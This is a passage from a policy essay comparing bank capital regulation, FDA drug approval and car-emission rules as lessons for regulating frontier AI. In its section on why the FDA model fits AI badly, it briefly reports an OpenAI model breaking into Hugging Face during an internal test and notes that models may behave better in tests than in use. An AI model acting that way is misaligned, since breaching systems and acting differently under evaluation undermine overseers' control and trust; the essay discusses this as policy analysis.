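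To avoid lock-in and leave room for methods to improve, the Basel Committee let banks on the advanced version estimate how much loss given default rises in a recession. It had considered writing a formula for the increase, but decided that a single formula would be inappropriate while bank practice was still developing. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) later compared the figures that nine large American banks assigned to the same loans. Only a few banks set default probabilities systematically above or below the median bank, but many did so for loss given default. As a result, banks with identical loans ended up with different capital requirements.

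The modelled loans in Germany carried risk weights about 12 percentage points lower than loans under the standard approach, or roughly €1 less capital per €100, although their losses were at least as high. For these loans, the modern rule protected the public less than the cruder one it replaced. It also made credit easier to get, as banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the added risk.

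### Trading losses and American lenders

Banks had been using their own models for trading since the 1990s. These models estimate value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators count the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

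*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009, when accuracy mattered most. The overall average of 0.54 looks excellent but hides this rise.

An exception is a loss larger than the bank's own forecast. A market crash would produce extra exceptions even at an honest bank, so to tell bad luck from dishonesty, the researchers looked at each bank's capital at the start of the quarter. If the banks' models were honest, poorly capitalised banks should have no more exceptions than well-capitalised ones. But a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average.

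The penalties provided a second test. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year stays in the regulators' green zone. A fifth moves it into the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, but further exceptions add comparatively little to the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Some of the banks over the threshold may have had worse models, though it is hard to see why model quality should drop so sharply at the fifth exception.

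Begley and colleagues also found a likely method. Value-at-risk should rise when markets become more volatile, but it responded less to recent volatility at banks that were short of capital. These banks seem to have used their freedom over the model's inputs to leave out unwelcome new data. They kept an outdated picture of the market because it was cheaper, not because a rule required it, and flexible regulation can't prevent this kind of lock-in.

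In the United States, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in default probability reached one percentage point, which Plosser and Santos calculate could raise the typical portfolio's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by as much as 33%. The bias was greater for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest these banks charged, much as in Germany.

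None of these studies had direct evidence of what bankers intended. But they cover different countries and kinds of risk, and the errors repeatedly appear where banks benefit from them.

### A floor made of fixed weights

The Basel II text from BIS, the bank for central banks, set transitional floors as a precaution, based on the 1988 rules, for banks moving to models. Their capital requirement could not fall below 95% of the old amount at first, then 90%, then 80%.

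In December 2017 the committee agreed on a permanent floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its models may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The same package raised the lowest default probability a bank may use and tightened the instructions for estimating the others. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

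For the loan in the worked example, the floor is $5.80 if the standard requirement is $8 per $100. A bank full of such loans that halved its estimate of the default probability from 1% to 0.5% would have to hold $5.80 rather than $5.57, so it would still save $1.59 of the original $1.82. The floor has a much larger effect when estimates are extreme. At a reported probability of 0.05%, it raises the requirement from $1.57 to $5.80. But a bank already at the floor gains nothing by choosing safer companies, which was the original complaint about the 1988 weights.

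Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, wanted to go much further. In a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, he argued that regulators should respond to complexity with simple rules, as a dog catches a frisbee without solving equations. The first Basel agreement ran to 30 pages and the third to 616. Complex models fit past data closely but can fail badly when conditions change. Among about 100 large banks on the eve of the crisis, the plain ratio of capital to total assets was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing banks that later failed from those that survived.

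A plain ratio hardly goes out of date, because it contains no estimate of risk. But this also means it treats a government bond like a speculative loan, so banks would shift towards speculative loans if it were the only rule. A sample of 100 banks in one crisis also can't show how the ratio would perform once every bank was managing its business around it. The committee eventually adopted both kinds of rule in Basel III, which sets a minimum ratio of 3% alongside the risk weights. The ratio limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by understating risk in its model, while the weights still require more capital for riskier assets.

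Checking models properly also takes a lot of work. The European Central Bank's review of its banks' models, launched in 2017, took more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models themselves would solve the problem, since banks would adapt to those too.

American law already had a stricter floor. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest US banks have had to meet the standard requirement in full as well as the one from their models. In July 2023 regulators proposed to stop using banks' models for credit risk and to raise large banks' requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against the plan, and the regulators never finalized it. On 19 March 2026 they issued a new package of proposals for banks of all sizes, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher on a Columbia Law School blog. By then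 more than eight years had passed since the international agreement, longer than OSHA takes on average to finish a major standard.

### Northern Rock and supervision by principle

Britain combined the Basel capital rules with a looser style of supervision. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks from the late 1990s until 2013, described its approach as "principles-based". It gave firms eleven broad principles, such as a duty to maintain adequate financial resources, and relied on their managers to work out how to meet them.

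Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, grew fast by borrowing from financial markets and selling securitised mortgages. Less than a quarter of its funding came from ordinary savers. When the markets froze in August 2007, it could not refinance its debts as they came due. In September, news that the Bank of England was supporting it set off the first run on a British bank in well over a century. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

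In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's internal models under the new capital rules. The bank's chief executive later told Parliament that the risk weight on its home loans had fallen from 50% to about 15%, which lowers the capital needed for a £100 mortgage from £4 to £1.20. In July, weeks before it needed emergency help, the bank announced plans to pay out more capital by raising its interim dividend 30%.

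Northern Rock ran out of cash while its borrowers could still repay their mortgages, so the risk weight on mortgages did not cause its failure. More capital might have reassured lenders, but it would not have replaced the missing funding. The Basel rules of the time did not require stable funding, and the committee set numerical requirements for it only after the crisis. The FSA's principle on adequate resources did cover the danger and was still current.

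The FSA's internal auditors published their review in March 2008 and blamed poor supervision of the bank. Staff had not pressed its managers on the weaknesses of a business that depended on market funding. The FSA had allowed three years between full assessments, the longest interval its system permitted, and had given the bank no programme for correcting its risks. Responsibility for the bank had passed between several department heads, and senior managers had not checked the team's work closely. The FSA concluded that its framework was sound and that its staff had applied it badly. It had an interest in that conclusion, since staffing is easier to fix than a regulatory approach. A year later the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, went further and said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

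### Old rules, gaming or weak supervision

Outdated content was a real problem only in the first period. By the late 1990s, the 1988 weights no longer matched what banks did, and the committee did not agree on a replacement until 2004. If outdated content had been the main problem, Basel II should have solved it, because it let the most sophisticated banks use the most up-to-date methods available.

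Weak supervision explains much of what happened at Northern Rock, where more visits and harder questions might have exposed the funding problem, but it explains less of what happened in Germany. Supervisors there examined each model and delayed approval when they were unsatisfied, but they could see only one bank's figures at a time and didn't have the interest rates that later gave the researchers their best clue. Schuett and colleagues' advice for AI relies on regulators to judge what they cannot specify, but even conscientious regulators could neither specify nor judge bank models very well.

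Gaming is the better explanation, because it appeared under both systems. Banks moved risk to wherever the fixed weights required too little capital, and later lowered the estimates they entered into the formula. But a supervisor could at least check that a bank had applied the fixed weights, which is why the committee brought them back as a floor.

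## Drug approval standards and the drug lag debate

Drug regulators can demand better evidence than bank supervisors, who had to judge models whose errors might not show for years, because a drug company can give a medicine to half of a group of patients and compare the two halves. Since 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required proof that new drugs work, and for most of that time critics have argued that its demands delay useful medicines. The FDA is an unusual test of the lock-in argument because its practices were often stricter than the law.

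### What the 1962 law required

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug unless the FDA objected in time. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more safety data. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

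The law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. It does not mention randomisation, in which chance decides who gets the drug, or specify how many studies are enough. FDA regulations later described what makes a study well controlled, and accept several kinds of comparison, including with past patients in some cases. Randomised trials became the norm as medical researchers adopted them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress in *An FDA for AI* that the agency's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research.

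The FDA read the plural "investigations" to mean at least two. There was a good statistical reason for this, which Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, set out while both were senior FDA officials. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial. If it has to succeed in two independent trials, the chance is much smaller:

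0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000

In 1997 Congress stated that the FDA could accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that two trials were no longer a statutory mandate after that. The FDA still normally expected two trials but made many exceptions. Downing and colleagues (2014) found that, among drugs the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of the approved uses rested on a single pivotal trial (one designed to support approval).

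### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and drugs that reached both countries usually reached Britain first. Wardell called the American delay the drug lag. For example, the FDA did not approve propranolol for angina until 1973, years after British doctors had begun to use it.

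A lag can also protect patients. Britain approved practolol, a related heart drug, in 1970, but the FDA never did. The drug turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the total effect of the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from the earlier years to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. The model implied that the number would have stayed near 40 without the amendments. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law and calculated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

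Critics raised three main objections:

- **Timing.** The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and a model fitted to about 15 years of data cannot easily separate the law from other causes.
- **Other countries.** Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law. On their figures, regulation had a substantial effect but did not cause the whole decline.
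- **Quality.** A count of new drugs includes useless ones. Peltzman argued that few of the earlier drugs were ineffective, judging partly by what doctors went on prescribing. But when the FDA reviewed medicines it had cleared before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

The lag in reviews later disappeared without any change to the 1962 standard. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Between 2001 and 2010, according to Downing and colleagues (2012), the FDA took a median of 322 days to approve a new medicine, compared with 366 days at the European agency and 393 in Canada. Much of the earlier delay in reviews therefore came from a shortage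 of staff. Review is only the last stage, however, and the trials before it take years.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before its review deadlines. Companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons at several times the rate of drugs approved at other times, and the drugs were also more likely to receive the FDA's most serious warning. FDA staff found errors in the data, which Carpenter and colleagues corrected, but they stood by the pattern. Withdrawals are rare, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. OSHA's experience suggested that deadlines help an agency finish its rules, but a deadline for judging a single product can push reviewers to decide before they are ready.

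### How evidence standards steer research

Evidence requirements also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Companies usually file for fixed-term patents before trials begin. If the FDA requires proof that a drug extends life, the company has to wait until enough patients have died to compare the trial's two groups. That may take months for an advanced cancer but more than a decade for an early one, and by then much of the patent term has passed.

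Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in records of cancer trials since 1973. Companies ran fewer trials for cancers whose patients live longer, and a rise of ten percentage points in five-year survival went with about 9% less research. To check whether companies were simply concentrating on the deadliest diseases, the researchers examined blood cancers separately. For these cancers, the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood counts that stand in for survival, and longer survival did not go with less research.

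They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. This is the best evidence in the drug case that a required measure can steer research away from useful work. But fixed patent terms and investors' impatience also contribute to the problem, and a longer period of market protection might fix it without changing the evidence standard. The comparison also covers only one group of cancers, which may differ from the others in ways that make research easier.

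### Accelerated approval

Surrogates are useful only if they predict what patients care about. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded death. In a later large trial that measured deaths, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Other surrogates have worked very well. The FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001 based on blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that the fall in deaths is visible in national cancer statistics.

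Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 after pressure from AIDS activists, is a compromise. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. In return, the company must complete confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they fail.

Accelerated approval has had mixed results. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29, some based on another surrogate measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

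Companies have little reason to hurry follow-up research once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research five years later. The FDA has also been slow to act on bad results. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

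A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer release a model on provisional evidence and finish testing later. The drug record suggests the law would need to specify in advance what happens if those tests are late or the results are bad.

### One error rate for every disease

The 2.5% threshold is another convention that the 1962 law does not mention. It treats all diseases alike, although the harm from a wrong decision varies greatly. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. In simplified form, their method minimises this sum:

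expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it anyway × harm of rejecting it)

For a trial of a given size, a looser threshold makes regulators more likely to approve a drug that doesn't work and less likely to reject one that does. The table uses invented figures for 100 candidate drugs, half of which work. The smaller of the two harms counts as 1 and the larger as 5.

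| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Total harm if rejection is worse | Total harm if approval is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 10 | 51 | 16 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 0.8 | 17 | 63 |

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, Isakov and colleagues found that the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than current practice.

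These numbers depend on how one weighs a death from disease against harm from a useless drug, and a looser threshold would also leave doctors less certain which drugs worked. But the calculation shows that a fixed threshold can be too strict for some drugs and too lax for others. An AI rule that set one pass mark for every dangerous capability would have the same fault, even if the test were current.

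### Animal tests

Animal testing looks like the clearest case of lock-in in drug regulation. *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, by the campaign group Species Unite, describes a federal mandate that lasted from 1938 until 2022, but the 1938 law did not single out animals. It required tests by "all methods reasonably applicable." The law followed a disaster in which a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Animal tests would have revealed the danger.

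Congress first mentioned animal tests in this context in 1962, when it let the FDA require reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a company tried a drug on people. This was one of several conditions the FDA could impose at its discretion. The agency's regulation on applications for human trials asked for studies in "laboratory animals or in vitro", meaning in a test tube or dish. A company with a convincing alternative therefore had some legal room to propose it, but decades of practice, guidance and international agreements encouraged animal testing.

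The belief that the law required animal tests may have mattered more than the law's wording. In December 2022 Congress replaced the phrase about animal tests with "nonclinical tests" and listed cell-based tests and computer models among the options. Companies did not switch immediately. FDA's progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), describes developers designing animal studies around "decades-old assumptions" about what the agency required. The agency has since published a searchable list of cases in which it accepts fewer animals or other methods.

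On 21 September 2026, nearly four years after Congress acted, the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout the relevant regulations. The agency said that the old wording could suggest that only animal tests were acceptable, and that the rule did not change the standard of evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), which had already passed in July after the Senate passed its own version, would give the FDA a year to make much the same change.

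The FDA's main plan, its April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies* calls the plan a significant departure from decades of agency practice.

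Antibodies are a sensible place to begin because animals' immune systems differ from ours. In 2006 six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed harmless in monkeys at up to 500 times the human dose. All six suffered a severe immune reaction and multiple organ failure. Researchers then developed tests that expose human blood or immune cells to a new antibody. But according to a paper the FDA cites, versions using whole blood predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

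In December 2025 the FDA proposed guidance under which many antibody developers could replace a six-month study in monkeys or other primates with a three-month one and a broader assessment of the risks. According to the FDA, a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates, which can cost $50,000 each:

144 × $50,000 = $7.2 million

That is only about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million that the agency says it costs to develop an antibody. Companies probably benefit more from the time saved.

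For many other drugs, a better method does not yet exist. The FDA acknowledges that scientists have validated alternatives for some purposes, such as detecting skin allergies, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing foetus. It also points out that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. This is weaker evidence against animal tests than it sounds, because many of those drugs fail because they don't work, which a safety test isn't meant to detect, and the figure leaves out dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped before they reached people.

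International sales are another obstacle, because a company that wants to sell in several countries has to satisfy the most cautious regulator among them. It may therefore run the animal study even if the FDA no longer wants it. Outside experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* also name international agreement as a remaining challenge.

So the statute's text did fall behind, and it probably helped keep an inferior test in use for some antibodies, but habit was the main reason the test persisted. Changing the statute allowed companies to use alternatives, but they also needed to know which ones reviewers would accept.

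### One pivotal trial

The two-trial standard similarly remained the FDA's default until February 2026, when Prasad and Makary announced that the new default would be one adequate and well-controlled trial combined with confirmatory evidence. That evidence might come from research on how the drug works, related drugs or patients' medical records. The FDA may still ask for a second trial, for example if the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial relied on a surrogate endpoint.

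The law had allowed approval based on a single trial for 29 years, and BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs had already reached the market with one pivotal study. Prasad and Makary replied that defaults influence people even when exceptions exist, and that companies were still unsure when one trial would be enough. A second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

Their main scientific argument is that researchers now understand drugs well enough before the trial to need less proof from it. To illustrate why this prior understanding matters, suppose 1,000 drugs enter pivotal trials, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

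| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

If half the candidates work, one trial is nearly as reliable as two and loses fewer good drugs. If only a tenth work, one in five drugs approved on a single trial would be ineffective unless regulators used the confirmatory evidence to screen them out. The FDA reports that more than 90% of drug candidates fail after animal testing, which suggests some caution about predicting a drug's effects, although many of them fail before a pivotal trial.

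Prasad and Makary add that two poorly designed trials prove little, and that reviewers could spend more time improving a single trial. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA followed the policy with revised draft guidance in June. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, published on 3 December, European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally strong, but in September their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

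Prasad and Makary had both left their posts by December. Because they had changed the agency's practice and not the law, their successors could restore the two-trial default without an act of Congress. Such flexibility lets a regulator quickly lower its standards as well as drop old methods.

### Why the FDA model fits frontier AI badly

Several politicians and researchers have proposed an FDA for AI, and some versions would let government block a model's release. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse the next step. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more because they need approval, and they behave well towards the regulator because their future profits depend on getting their next products approved.

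This works for medicines partly because a drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. It also helps that regulators know which companies are developing a drug and can see that a trial is taking place. They know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often these occur by studying large groups of patients. Doctors, insurers and courts then help control how people use the drug.

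Frontier AI lacks several of these conditions:

- **The product changes.** A customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools after approval, which may make it more dangerous.
- **The harm can come first.** A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, but someone can steal or misuse a model before its release. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which an approval decision at release would have come too late to prevent.
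- **Nobody knows the full list of harms.** Testers mostly look for dangers that they have already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.
- **Developers are harder to observe.** The companies keep much of their testing secret, and a developer in another country may avoid the rules altogether.

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. One is enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development. The other, perhaps the greater, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk comparable to the measurements drug regulators use. A law that adopted the FDA's procedure today would have to specify an evaluation as the basis for approval, and tests of dangerous capabilities have typically stayed useful for about a year or less.

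They leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, which becomes more practical if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and regulators can detect large training runs from the computing power they use. Meanwhile, regulators could use registration, reporting duties and incident records to learn which risks to measure and how. American drug law developed in this way. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines from sale, a 1938 law added review before sale, and a 1962 law required proof of effectiveness. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation but also calls for other measures to be in place first.

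The problem with this gradual path is that each of the later drug laws followed a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, and that this could justify strict rules before regulators have finished learning how to write them.

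## Car exhaust and power-station rules that pushed technology forward

American drug laws required companies to run tests that scientists already knew how to do. In 1970, by contrast, Congress set limits on exhaust pollution that no production car could meet and gave manufacturers about four years to find a way. Scholars call this technology-forcing, because a firm has to develop something new or stop selling. The deadlines slipped, but the technology was developed. This is the best evidence against the lock-in argument, which assumes that rules trail behind technology.

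### A 90% cut by 1975

Carmakers voluntarily fitted one simple emission-control device to cars sold in California in 1961, then largely waited for governments to require more. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left everyone short of information.

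The law of 31 December 1970 required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, a year later. Congress based the figure on an estimate of how clean city air needed to be, not on what engineers thought possible. The lawmakers' stated aim, quoted by Judge Leventhal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), was to "force the state of the art".

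The limits were performance-based, and a car had to keep meeting them on a standard test for 50,000 miles. The table gives the main limits in grams per mile. Most of the figures come from the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

| Car or limit | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
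| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limit, 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| National limit, 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Congress allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, a provision one senator called an escape hatch. To get the delay, a manufacturer had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available.

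Five manufacturers applied for a delay in 1972. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars, of which only one had met both limits and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The agency adjusted the figures for lead in the fuel, wear, and the difference between a prototype and a production car. It then refused the delay, saying the companies had not proved the limits unachievable. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits if they could replace worn parts and buy cleaner fuel.

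A federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973, holding that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one. In April the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the one-year delay but set the interim limits in the table. He chose California's limits so that every 1975 car shipped there, about a tenth of national sales, would need a catalytic converter. Manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters for this smaller market before they had to fit them nationwide.

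A catalytic converter is a canister in a car's exhaust pipe. Its metal coating, usually platinum and palladium, helps unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also required larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974. Almost all carmakers adopted converters in 1975, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board.

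Honda instead developed the CVCC engine, which used a small side chamber of fuel-rich mixture to ignite a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, which left less pollution to clean up. Nader pointed out at the time, in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, that EPA tests had already shown Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, meeting the 1975 limits that Detroit's carmakers called impossible. Ruckelshaus accepted that such engines might be better in the long run, but nobody at the hearings seriously argued that the whole industry could change engines in time to meet demand for 1975 cars.

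If Congress had required catalysts by name, Honda would have had to fit a device its engine did not need. The law also let the firms that did use catalysts take different approaches. Ford coated a single ceramic block, General Motors filled its converters with pellets, and Chrysler tried an engine that burned a leaner fuel mixture.

The full cuts took effect later than planned. In June 1975 President Ford wanted to hold the existing limits until 1981, citing newly recognised health risks from converters and the chance to save fuel (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the other two until 1981, and it relaxed the planned nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams. Manufacturers then turned to three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides and rely on electronic engine control.

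The industry correctly said that its whole fleet could not meet the original date, but it misjudged what would happen if it had to try. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had warned that the law could stop car production. The EPA later put the cost of the 90% cut at about $750 a car. New cars are now 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

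### Why carmakers took the threat seriously

Carmakers faced a similar demand over airbags at the same time. In 1970 the federal agency for car safety, with airbags in mind, ruled that cars must protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, rather than complexity or cost. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so it was always worth lobbying for more time. The EPA could extend its deadline by only one year, after which manufacturers had to persuade Congress.

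Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this treats the technology as a black box. Manufacturers had put both devices in some cars by the mid-1970s, but the two were not necessarily equally ready for mass production. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but Gerard and Lave's explanation fits the dates better, since most of the delay to airbags came after working systems existed.

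The EPA's threat to shut down the car industry was never wholly believable, because more than a quarter of the non-farm workforce depended on the industry in some way. The appeals court doubted that the agency would ever do it. The court also noted that Ford seemed to be ahead on emissions. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute because other carmakers had failed to meet them, Ford might be left selling cars that were more expensive or drove worse than its rivals'. A threat that firms expect the government to withdraw can therefore put a firm that prepares to comply at a disadvantage.

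Gerard and Lave suggest that Chrysler held back on research because it did not expect enforcement, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily, as reported in *Regulator credibility*, a blog post that reproduces part of a 2008 book on low-carbon innovation. Deadlines for factories and power stations also lost their force once it became clear that the EPA would not close plants, according to *Radical Technology-Forcing*.

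Judging by patents, research on car emission controls closely followed the politics of regulation. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, identified 2,098 American patents on these controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, then fell to fewer than 50 a year until the late 1980s, when tougher limits were again on the way. In a statistical model that accounted for car patents of every kind, higher compliance costs were associated with more emission patents from both carmakers and their suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two strictest laws. For 1978–81, after Congress had granted its delays, the relationship was weakly negative.

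The study covers one industry under one country's laws, so it has no unregulated group for comparison. But it is hard to think of a reason other than regulation why firms would twice rush to patent devices that customers had never asked for.

### Scrubbers by law

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages the lungs. The first national limit applied to plants begun after August 1971 and capped emissions at 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. Utilities could meet the cap by burning low-sulphur coal, most of which came from the western states. In 1977 Congress also required new plants to remove a set share of the gas from their smoke. The share was generally 90%, or 70% if a plant's final emissions were below 0.6 pounds per million Btu.

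In practice, only a scrubber, which sprays the smoke with a chemical such as limestone slurry, could meet this requirement, although it looks like a performance rule because it names a percentage and no machine. A plant burning western coal that would release 1 pound per million Btu untreated was already under the cap, but it still had to build a scrubber and remove 70%. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) explains that Congress wanted this partly to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, whose customers might otherwise have switched to low-sulphur coal.

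In 1990 Congress replaced the percentage requirement with a market in emission permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they released, and those that cut their emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to the rest. The change let Popp compare what inventors did under each system.

Patenting on sulphur dioxide control was higher before 1990 than after it, contrary to the expectation that markets produce more invention. Popp therefore examined what the inventions did by matching the patents to 180 scrubbers in a federal survey of power stations. The survey recorded when each scrubber started up, what it cost to run and what share of the gas it removed.

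He first needed a measure of the knowledge available to an engineer in any given year. Adding up every patent since 1900 would not do, because old ideas go out of date and new ones take time to reach the market. Popp gave each patent a weight that depends on its age in years, s:

weight = e^(−0.1 × s) × (1 − e^(−0.25 × (s + 1)))

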